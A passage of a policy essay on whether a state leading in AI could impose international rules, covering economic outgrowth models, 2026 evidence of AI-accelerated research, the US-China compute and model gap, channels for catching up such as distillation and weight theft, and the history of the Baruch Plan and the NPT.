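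A follower might also respond by becoming more dangerous. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* considers possible counters that include a larger nuclear arsenal and "doomsday weapons", such as biological weapons and "salted" bombs, which spread extra radioactive fallout. A leader that set out to make AI safe could therefore end up facing other states armed with these weapons.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

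A state might avoid the nuclear problem by becoming so rich that others have little choice but to follow it. Tom Davidson examines this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) and calls the conclusions tentative. Today, an economy can't quickly turn extra output into extra workers, because people take decades to raise and educate. With sufficiently advanced AI and robots, it could use the extra output to build more AI and robot workers. These would produce still more output, and growth would keep accelerating.

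Davidson represents this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is an economy's initial output, Y(t) is its output after time t, and k is a constant. This is Ord's equation with r = 2, applied to a whole economy instead of an AI. In this model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so a bigger economy starts ahead and also grows faster.

Suppose a leader produces 60% of the world's output and everyone else produces 40%. If neither side trades with the other or copies its technology, the leader will have grown tenfold by the time the others have grown two and a half times. Its share will then be about 86%. To reach 99%, it has to grow nearly 200-fold, which takes almost eight doublings. Economies have recently doubled about every 30 years, so at that rate this would take more than two centuries. Davidson thinks doubling times could eventually fall to weeks, but notes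 that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

Davidson then adds trade, which makes the leader's position harder. Countries that trade freely grow as if they were one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if every country began to accelerate at the same time, the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output. Davidson finds it plausible that the United States could reach that share, because Britain's share rose about eightfold during the industrial revolution. If the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's, now 25 to 75, rose eightfold, the United States would have roughly 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

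No country makes everything it needs, either. The United States depends on foreign suppliers such as ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. In that case, a leader with more than half of world output would keep its share. It might accept a brief loss for lasting dominance, or use the threat of ending trade to negotiate a better deal.

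Davidson worries most about the objection that followers could copy the leader. A follower can adopt inventions that took the leader years to develop, which is how Japan and China grew so fast in the twentieth century. The leader's own companies would help followers catch up. Davidson imagines American AI directing workers in German factories, because Germany has the workers and machines. The robots built there would then build the next generation in Germany too. To stop this, the US government would have to block profitable sales to friendly countries, making the US poorer in the short run.

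Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only through a determined and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. He thinks this is most likely to happen if the United States and its allies act as a bloc to outgrow authoritarian states. One commenter on LessWrong, replying to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, expects less leakage once AIs do the research, because there would be no human researchers to bribe or recruit as spies. That would help the leader guard its methods, but customers could still learn how its robots work by taking them apart.

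Davidson deliberately leaves war out of the model. A country on its way to producing 99% of the world's output would alarm every nuclear power long before it got there, and they might intervene. If the leader succeeded, it could perhaps make its position permanent by claiming energy and materials in space, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth.

### Invention and adoption

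Davidson's example of the German factories raises doubt about whether a country wins by being first. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a country gains more from spreading an important technology through its economy than from inventing it. Ding is writing about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which become valuable when thousands of ordinary businesses learn to use them.

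Ding's historical cases fit this view. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economy, which Ding credits to the spread of machine tools and standardised parts across American industry. In the 1980s Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. It didn't, partly because American companies adopted computers more widely. In Ding's account, the winners had many reasonably well-trained engineers, which mattered more than having a few brilliant inventors.

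For AI, this means a state with slightly worse models could gain more power from them if it had more factories, engineers and willing customers. Fearon reaches a similar conclusion about armed forces. A brilliant plan for drone swarms still depends on production lines and on thousands of small decisions by people who often want different things. Fearon suggests that the greatest military benefit may go to whichever state uses AI to make its defence industry much more efficient, and that doing so is largely a political and organisational problem.

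Military procurement can be slow. Lockheed Martin won the contract for the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the first squadron was ready for combat in 2015. But a country under threat can produce weapons much faster. Ukraine made a few thousand drones in 2022 and well over a million in 2024.

Ding's theory is also limited here, because the industrial transitions Ding studied took decades while people learned new skills, and a superintelligence would already have those skills. It could train workers, redesign a factory around its existing machines, and answer questions all day, so adoption could be far quicker than it was with electricity. But if the lead lasted only months, the leading state would still be fighting mostly with the equipment it had when the lead began.

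### What the evidence of 2026 shows

Nobody knows whether AI will make research two, ten or thirty times faster, but there is now some evidence about how the acceleration began. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

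Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used an index combining many benchmarks and found scores for Anthropic's models rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the figure to 1.4.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that faster growth in computing power did not explain the current acceleration in AI progress. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI's own help with the research, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) extrapolates from METR's assessment that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without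 people, could be less than a year away. He calls the extrapolation naive and allows that bottlenecks could still appear.

Outsiders can't check much of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could speed up other developers.

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report on one of its models, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. AI was automating parts of the work, but people remained involved. In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini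 releases* (2026) explains that he meant AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors.

The two Google statements may be compatible. AI can help greatly with coding and debugging while experiments, computing power or human decisions keep the whole research process from speeding up, as in Kwa's bottleneck argument. The situation may also have changed in the weeks between the two statements. The safety report deserves more weight than the interview because it assesses the whole research process, and Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for the speed-up. The difference between Google and Anthropic is harder to explain. One company may have gained more from AI, or they may be measuring different things.

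AI had probably begun to speed up AI research by late 2026, perhaps by a factor of two at one leading company and by much less at another. At twice the normal speed, a six-month lead is equivalent to a year of research at the normal pace. At 1.4 times, it is equivalent to about eight months. Neither comes close to the gap between the coalition and Iraq, although METR's finding gives no reason to expect the acceleration to stop at a factor of two. These measurements cover only AI research, so they are weak evidence of how quickly AI could develop a new missile or fill a factory with robots.

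### How much power each route would need

How much power the leading state needs depends on the rule and on how it gets others to follow it. An advantage like the one the US-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991 would probably be enough to force rules on a state without nuclear weapons, though the leading state would need actual weapons and the will to keep enforcing the rules for years. A lead of a few months is unlikely to give it the disarming first strike or the defence against retaliation that it would need to force rules on China or Russia.

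Threats short of invasion could still work on smaller matters. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear states to an auction in which they bid with the risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can outbid the stronger one. China would hardly risk nuclear war to avoid publishing safety test results, but it might to resist a ban on automated AI research if it believed the ban would leave it permanently at America's mercy. Such a ban would therefore be the hardest rule for the leader to impose through threats, even though it would matter most to the leader.

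The leader might offer other states medicines, energy technology or access to advanced AI in return for their agreement. But the more it shared, the faster they would catch up, so a leader that wanted to outgrow the rest of the world would have to withhold these things and would have less to bargain with.

A state's leverage from market access depends more on having customers than on having superintelligence. Better AI would add to that leverage if buyers couldn't get it anywhere else. If Chinese AI is nearly as good, buyers can turn to it to avoid conditions they don't like.

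The state with the most advanced AI might also be the first to find out which safety tests work and which dangers are real, and other governments could adopt its methods to protect themselves. For them to do so, the leading state would have to publish what it had learned, including some details that a company trying to stay ahead would prefer to redact.

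## How long would the leader stay ahead?

Even if the leading state tries to keep its methods secret, rivals can rediscover the methods, copy the models, steal both, or get around its trade restrictions. How long the lead lasts depends on how quickly they do so. In late 2026, the United States is months ahead of China in AI models but years ahead in compute. People who disagree about how long its lead will last mostly disagree about which matters more.

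### How far ahead is the United States?

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single index of AI capability. Every model that has topped the index since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In November 2026, Dan Wang estimated the US lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Later that month, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind under export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

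Stanford University's AI Index seems to contradict this. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reports that Stanford found the gap had "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. But a small percentage can represent months of work. On Epoch AI's index, the best models with downloadable weights have trailed the best closed ones by eight points in 2026. That is roughly 5% of the score of a leading model at the end of 2025, which was about 152, and Epoch AI equates it to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

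Epoch's seven-month figure also measures how long ago American models were as good as today's best Chinese ones. For setting norms, the relevant figure is how long China will need to match what the United States has now. The two figures are equal only if both countries advance at the same speed. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. A follower eight points behind would need about seven months to reach the leader's current level at that speed, and nearly 14 months at half that speed.

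None of these figures covers models that companies keep to themselves. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) mentions that Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners in April 2026 and that OpenAI cancelled a release in September. If American labs used each new model internally for three months before selling it, while Chinese labs released theirs at once, a seven-month gap between public models would mean a ten-month gap between the best ones. But Chinese labs may hold models back too, and nobody has published a measurement comparing the two countries' unreleased models. The lead in unreleased models could become the most important one, because companies would use them to automate AI research.

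The lead in compute is much larger. Parrack puts it at about nine to one, Wang at seven to one, and ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* at roughly ten to one. At nine to one, China would need just over three years to reach what the United States has today if its compute doubled every year.

### How a follower catches up

Most ways of catching up give the follower a model, or the knowledge to make one, but not the chips to run it. The speeds in this table are rough estimates.

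| Channel | What the follower gets | Does it supply compute? | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent discovery | Methods | No | Months |
| Distillation | Some of a model's abilities | No | Weeks or months after the model becomes available |
| Theft of weights | A complete model | No | Hours or days, once a thief has access |
| Theft of methods | The means to build later models | No | Days to steal, months to use |
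| Smuggled chips | Chips to keep | Yes | Months |
| Rented foreign data centres | Temporary use of chips | Yes | Days or weeks |
| Open-weight release | A complete model | No | Hours |

**Independent discovery.** Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* suggests that labs with little compute can keep up by inventing better methods, picking up other labs' ideas, or benefiting from a "four minute mile" effect, in which knowing that something is possible makes it easier to do. For example, in September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, but didn't explain how it had trained the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later.

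DeepSeek published its method, so American labs could use it too. Epoch points out that if both sides gain equally from a new technique, a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold. A new technique helps a follower catch up only if it helps labs with little compute more than labs with a lot. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* finds no strong evidence that Chinese labs use compute more efficiently than American ones, since most advances soon reach the other country.

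A lab can distill another developer's model by sending it many questions and training on the answers. The lab can thereby acquire skills that cost the original developer a great deal to create. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected almost half of its traffic to that model within a day.

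Companies can block suspicious accounts, but they can't easily sell a model's answers to millions of customers while hiding them from one competitor. They can prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on those answers, by not releasing the model, but then they lose the revenue. The competitor also needs a reasonably good model to start with, and it learns what the original model answers without learning how the developer built it.

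A rival that steals the leader's model weights gets everything the model can do. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer in a little over two hours. Companies can slow theft by limiting how fast data leaves their systems. At a hundredth of that speed, the transfer would take about nine days, which gives security staff more time to notice it.

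Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight, and cites RAND's 2024 finding that leading labs aren't on course to secure themselves against a state. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on the security of American labs, also describes frontier research as vulnerable to Chinese espionage and sabotage. Besides hacking, it covers physical security, the hardware supply chain and lab staff.

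Stolen methods can be worth more than stolen weights in the long run, because a thief who has the methods can build the next model too. A stolen model slowly goes out of date, although it could help the thief rediscover the methods. People also take some knowledge of the methods with them when they change jobs, so security at the data centre isn't enough.

**Smuggled and rented chips.** The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. Smugglers buy chips through companies in other countries and ship them to China. The Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Chinese companies can also rent chips in foreign data centres. Anthropic says Chinese labs have stayed close because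 of such loopholes and distillation.

Rented chips are easier to take away than smuggled ones, because the owner can cut off the customer. The US government can also give up some of its advantage voluntarily. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell approved Chinese customers its H200 chip, which is much more powerful than the chips earlier rules allowed.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch. A leading state that offers other countries AI in return for safety commitments therefore competes with free models only a few months behind its own.

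Chinese open-weight models have spread even in the United States. Airbnb has used Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and the maker of the coding tool Cursor has used a Chinese model.

Open release also helps Chinese developers cope with their shortage of chips. They need compute to train a model, but their customers supply the compute to run it. Bresnick (2026) observes in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the infrastructure behind America's advantage in chips and cloud services therefore helps Chinese models spread. This increases China's influence over customers abroad, but it doesn't help China's army or researchers run more AI at home. Anthropic reports that Chinese labs have begun to keep their best models proprietary, so the supply of free models may not last.

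### Can China make up the difference in compute?

People who expect the American lead to last reply that a rival can't copy compute. China can download a model in an afternoon, but a chip factory takes years to build and needs machines that only a few foreign companies make.

Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, which found that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's output could still grow during that time. If it rose by half while Nvidia's tripled, the percentage would still halve. Two other American companies, Google and Amazon, also make their own AI chips.

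The comparison exaggerates the gap between the countries because China has other chipmakers and a stock of imported chips. This is partly why estimates put the overall gap at around nine to one instead of 25 to one. Still, Anthropic sees little sign that China will catch up soon. Chinese factories lack the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and they can't make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting American chips "huge, really huge".

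AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* makes the same case in a scenario that runs through 2028. China steals American methods and finished models, yet stays three to six months behind because it lacks the chips to use them as well as America does. AI Futures Project expects China to make large numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if enforcement remains mediocre. Strict enforcement, extended to equipment and components, could delay this until the late 2030s.

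Compute helps a country in two ways. First, it lets the country run more AI. If both countries had the same model, one with nine times the compute could run about nine times as many copies, which could work as engineers, analysts or cyber defenders. Parrack gives a larger ratio for a case in which China uses half its compute for research. If China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine, the United States could match China's research compute with half a unit and have 8.5 units left for everything else, which is 17 times China's remaining half unit. If three American labs each matched China's research compute separately, the ratio would be 15.

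The second benefit is faster research. Labs find better methods by running experiments, and a lab with more chips can run more of them at once. Anthropic therefore argues that an advantage in compute leads to an advantage in algorithms. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) provides some support. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more compute for their experiments. Counting this extra compute reduces AI's own share of Anthropic's acceleration from METR's estimate of 80% to less than half.

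### What 3.5 times the compute is worth

Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. This is smaller than the ninefold gap between the countries because each country divides its compute among several companies and uses, and research speed depends on how much a single lab has. Parrack thinks the extra compute might make research about 1.9 times as fast when both labs have equally good AI.

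Having 3.5 times the compute makes research only 1.9 times as fast because some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and the thousandth idea tested in a month is probably worse than the tenth. Since 1.9 is close to the square root of 3.5, a convenient rule is that four times the compute makes research twice as fast.

The model Tadepalli uses, which comes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, allows a rough check of Parrack's estimate. It makes the rate of progress proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. If the American lab has 3.5 times the compute and the same labour, its research is 1.76 times as fast. If it also has 3.5 times the effective labour, because AI does the research and more chips run more AI, its research is 3.5 times as fast. Parrack's estimate is therefore near the cautious end for a world of automated research,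 although AI researchers working in parallel would probably duplicate some of one another's work.

China could reduce the advantage by giving all its compute to one project, which Parrack lists among the objections to the argument. Suppose the largest American lab has a quarter of American compute, or 2.25 units on the scale where China has one. By the square-root rule, its research would be about 1.5 times as fast as that of a Chinese project using all of China's compute. A single American project with all nine units would be three times as fast. Either government would sacrifice a lot by concentrating its compute this way, because its other companies would have no chips left to serve customers.

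### What happens if China steals the best model?

Suppose the American lead is seven months, and China then steals the leading lab's weights and all its methods. The lead in models drops to zero. If the American lab's research remains 1.9 times as fast, each month it makes the progress that the Chinese lab makes in 1.9 months, so the lead grows by 0.9 months per month. After six months it is 5.4 months, and after about eight it is back to seven. (A comparison like Epoch's, which looks backwards, would take nearly 15 months to show a seven-month gap again.)

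So a leader with more compute could recover from one theft. But if China stole everything every six months, the lead would never exceed 5.4 months and would average 2.7 months. If China had permanent access to the lab's systems, there would be no gap between the two countries' models, however many chips the United States had.

A thief would have fewer chips to run the stolen model, but could still run many copies of it. If the American lab could run a million AI researchers as good as human experts, a lab with 3.5 times less compute could run nearly 300,000, far more than any company employs today. Having more AI researchers would help the leader with economic growth and many kinds of defence, but it would offer less protection if the follower needed only one good plan for hiding its missiles.

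If a theft happened a year before AI could automate research, the leader would probably have time to recover. During an intelligence explosion, taking eight months to recover could be too slow, because the follower would have the same automated researchers just when the leader was supposed to gain a decisive advantage from having them first.

### Algorithms spread more easily than chips

Figures that Anthropic published on 4 December 2026 make compute look like a weaker barrier. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by the company's chief science officer, reports that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had usually guessed higher. Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource"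 for AI research.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Kaplan uses these results to show how much reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback, can add without any improvement in pretraining. A rival that learned to do this stage well could make similar gains with a pretrained model it already had.

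A training run of 10²⁶ operations is within a follower's reach. About 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, could complete one in three months at 40% of their rated speed. That number of chips is less than a quarter of the middle estimate for AI chips smuggled into China in 2024. The most capable models may need more computation. Replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov notes that because Kaplan used the word "most", Anthropic's largest models could have exceeded 10²⁶ operations.

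The training run for a finished model is also a small part of a leading lab's spending. At $2 per chip per hour, the run above would cost about $140 million. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Much of the rest goes on serving customers and on experiments, many of which fail. A rival that steals a method gets the result without paying for the failed experiments. Kaplan's figures and Anthropic's earlier argument are therefore compatible, because compute matters much more for discovering a method than for applying it afterwards.

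Some methods favour the lab with more chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of a model processes each piece of text. In his invented figures, it makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run of 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient in one of 10²⁵. A follower that could do only small runs would gain little from copying this method. But Chinese labs can already do runs large enough to benefit from much of what they copy.

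A large lead in compute can produce only a short lead in model ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so reaching a given level of ability takes about a sixth as much compute a year later. At that rate, if an American lab trained with 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese lab using the same methods, the Chinese lab would reach the American lab's present level in about eight months, or about six if its compute also doubled each year.

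These results are close to the gap that Epoch measures, so the present gap is roughly what one would expect if Chinese labs had every American method and lacked only chips. In that case, the lead would stay at several months as long as the ratio of compute stayed the same, and it would shorten if algorithms improved faster. If they improved twice as fast, with efficiency rising 36-fold a year, an eight-month lead would shrink to about four months, though each month would represent more progress.

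### Earlier technology races

Short leads over the nearest rival are common in the history of military technology. In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists when various states first acquired strategically important technologies. For five of those technologies, the table gives the first two states to acquire them.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 years |
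| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | Under 1 year |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 3 weeks |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 5 years |

Such dates can make the follower look closer to the leader than it was, because a state can match a leader's first success without matching its forces. The Soviet device of 1953 got only part of its energy from fusion, and the Soviet Union did not test a true two-stage hydrogen bomb until 1955. The American astronaut of 1961 went up and came straight down, whereas Yuri Gagarin had orbited the Earth.

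States further behind took much longer. China tested its first fission bomb 19 years after the United States and launched its first astronaut 42 years after the Soviet Union. The short gaps come from a contest between two rich states that were both determined not to lose. The United States and China today are more like that pair than like the states that came later.

Bostrom uses the record to consider whether two projects could go through an intelligence explosion at the same time. They probably could if the explosion took many years, but if it took days or weeks, a project a few months ahead would finish before the next began. The historical gaps don't show how fast AI will develop, and none of the technologies in the table could help design its own successor.

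### When could a lead of months grow?

Researchers at RAND distinguish two views of advanced AI. In the first, AI resembles earlier technologies, and rivals catch up by investing and imitating, though how fast is uncertain. In the second, the leader's advantage reinforces itself and can become permanent. Both could be right under different conditions, because the effect of an advantage in compute depends on whether methods spread.

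If methods spread freely, the follower stays several months behind, as in the calculation with sixfold annual progress. If the leader keeps its methods and models to itself, its lead grows because its research is faster. A lead that starts at seven months and grows by 0.9 months each month would exceed 12 months after half a year and reach nearly 18 after a full year. That is within the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants.

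The United States has had more compute than China throughout the period that Epoch measures, yet its lead has never exceeded 14 months. If American research had been 1.9 times as fast since the start of 2023 and nothing had leaked, the lead would have grown by more than three years. It may have grown less partly because compute made less difference before AI could do research itself, and the rest of the shortfall is probably due to American advances spreading to China. Anthropic believes that governments and companies can stop much of this spread by closing loopholes and blocking distillation, but some of it comes from published papers and competent Chinese researchers, and export controls affect neither.

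For the lead to keep growing, the leader would have to protect its weights and methods against a determined state for as long as the acceleration continued. It would probably have to use its best models internally for long periods before selling them, because customer access makes distillation possible. Export controls would have to hold, and the leader would have to spend enough of its compute on research. If China responded by putting all its chips into one project, the American advantage in speed would shrink.

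Even a constant lead in time could become a larger lead in capability if AI progress sped up further progress enough, as in Ord's equation with r above 1. The leader would still need to prevent theft, because theft would end both leads.

The timing of an intelligence explosion also matters. The AI Futures Project thinks that one before 2030 would favour the United States, but that in the 2030s China would be "in a strong position", with its own chips and far more electricity.

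## What did the United States achieve with its nuclear monopoly?

From July 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, a much clearer lead than any state has in AI today. Aschenbrenner bases his plan on what he thinks American nuclear leadership achieved. In *Situational Awareness*, he calls the American bargain, which offered countries peaceful nuclear technology in return for nonproliferation, "the only path that's been shown to work".

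Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, partly agree. For powerful technologies with military uses, they find only one multilateral arrangement with a strong precedent: nonproliferation combined with norms about use. Nuclear nonproliferation has worked fairly well, since more than 30 states have considered building the bomb and only nine have it today. But the United States tried and failed to set the rules in 1946, when it was the only state with the bomb. The lasting treaty came in 1968, when four other states had the bomb and the United States was working closely with its main rival, the Soviet Union.

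### The offer of 1946

In January 1946, the United Nations General Assembly created a commission on atomic energy in its first resolution. Two months later, a group under the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants. The same uranium and plants can be used for power stations or bombs, so the group doubted that inspectors could keep a national nuclear industry peaceful. Under its plan, if a government built such a plant of its own, that alone would show it was breaking the rules.

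Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman sent to the commission, presented a tougher version on 14 June. Under his plan, states that broke the rules would face swift punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect an offender. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months, then work out the means of control. The veto would stay. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its own programme while the Americans still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's required the Americans to destroy their bombs in return for a promise from a country closed to outside inspection.

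Moscow had other reasons to refuse. Foreign surveyors would have seen much of Soviet industry, and the United States could expect friendly states to outvote the Soviet Union in the new authority. Even after giving up their bombs, the Americans would still have known how to make them. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb, so he may have been unwilling to accept any limit, however fair the terms.

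The United States did little to reassure him. It tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, within weeks of Baruch's speech. In August, it passed a law that stopped officials from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain, whose scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project. This secrecy protected the monopoly, but it also contributed to Britain's decision the following January to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952.

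At the end of 1946, the commission approved Baruch's approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote could not bind the Soviet Union, and the talks gradually ended without agreement. Emery-Xu and colleagues think governments should reconsider an international monopoly, this time for AI. A monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring than limits on many national programmes, though states might have to give up some sovereignty.

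The American monopoly ended sooner than Washington expected. In July 1949, the CIA judged that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first bomb in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, using a close copy of an American design that spies had supplied. Aschenbrenner wants the leader to make its offer once it is clearly going to win, but a leader that misjudges its rival's progress by four years could easily wait too long.

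### Was the monopoly a fair test?

Defenders of Aschenbrenner's view can reply that the United States was much weaker in 1946 than the word "monopoly" suggests. It had two bombs at the end of 1945, nine a year later, and 13 at the end of 1947. Crews needed days to assemble each one. The Soviet army was in the middle of Europe. The United States could have done terrible damage to Soviet cities, but it probably could not have conquered the country or prevented an invasion of Western Europe, so its lead did not give it a decisive strategic advantage.

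The United States had 50 bombs by the end of 1948, but its monopoly still gave it limited leverage. In June 1948, the Soviet Union closed the roads and railways into West Berlin. The United States moved bombers to Britain, the same type that had attacked Hiroshima. This may have discouraged Stalin from shooting down the aircraft that supplied the city, but he kept the routes closed until May 1949.

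The United States also chose not to use its monopoly to coerce the Soviet Union into accepting international control of atomic energy. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the late 1940s that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted such control. Truman never made that threat, and in September 1950 he publicly rejected preventive war. The offer that failed in 1946 therefore came without an ultimatum, and nobody knows whether an ultimatum would have worked.

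This reply weakens the case against Aschenbrenner, but his plan still depends on a democracy that would enforce its norms, and the United States, the only democracy to have held a monopoly on a weapon of this kind, declined to do so. A future government might act differently. Emery-Xu and colleagues see no reason to assume that whoever develops transformative AI would show the same restraint, which is as much a warning about the plan as a point in its favour.

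### The rules that came later

President Eisenhower made a more generous offer in his "Atoms for Peace" speech on 8 December 1953. He proposed that the nuclear powers give uranium to an international agency for peaceful use. The United States then began helping dozens of countries to build research reactors and train engineers. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear technology and check that countries didn't divert it to weapons.

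The United States did use technical help to win support for rules, as Aschenbrenner says, but the help came first and the early conditions were weak. In the 1950s, Canada supplied India with a reactor and the United States supplied heavy water for it, in return for a promise of peaceful use. India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear test, in 1974. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Labrosse, 2017), a collection of reviews of nonproliferation research, the historian Elisabeth Roehrlich notes that scholars often think Atoms for Peace helped the bomb spread. A leader that shares AI models before settling the conditions would run the same risk.

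In the 1950s, the United States stationed nuclear weapons in allied countries, and in 1958 it resumed nuclear cooperation with Britain. The Soviet Union assisted China's nuclear programme until 1959. France tested a bomb in 1960 and China tested one in 1964. By August 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union were worried enough about the spread of nuclear weapons to present identical drafts of a non-proliferation treaty.

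The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force in 1970. It recognises the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states and forbids them to transfer the weapons. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections. In return, they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

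The table lists the main steps, how many states had tested a bomb by the time of each, and what each step required of the Soviet Union, the main rival of the United States.

| Year | Proposal or agreement | States that had tested a bomb | Limits on the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Baruch Plan | 1 | None, because Moscow refused |
| 1957 | IAEA founded | 3 | None on its weapons |
| 1963 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | 4 | No tests except underground |
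| 1968 | NPT | 5 | No passing weapons to others |
| 1972 | SALT I agreements | 5 | Caps on missiles and missile defences |

The United States accepted limits on itself in every agreement that limited the Soviet Union. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) left both free to build as many warheads as they liked. China, which had called the treaty unfair, didn't join until 1992. An AI regime modeled on the NPT could stop dozens of countries from building dangerous systems but leave the Chinese government's project untouched, whereas Aschenbrenner wants norms that bind China.

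### Why two rivals worked together

Political scientists used to explain the NPT in two ways. Some saw a grand bargain, in which most states gave up the bomb because they preferred a world where few had it. Others saw a cartel of nuclear powers imposing an unfair rule on everyone else. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, combine the two views in a game-theoretic model of how states respond to one another's choices. They test it against the treaty's negotiation and a dataset of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply.

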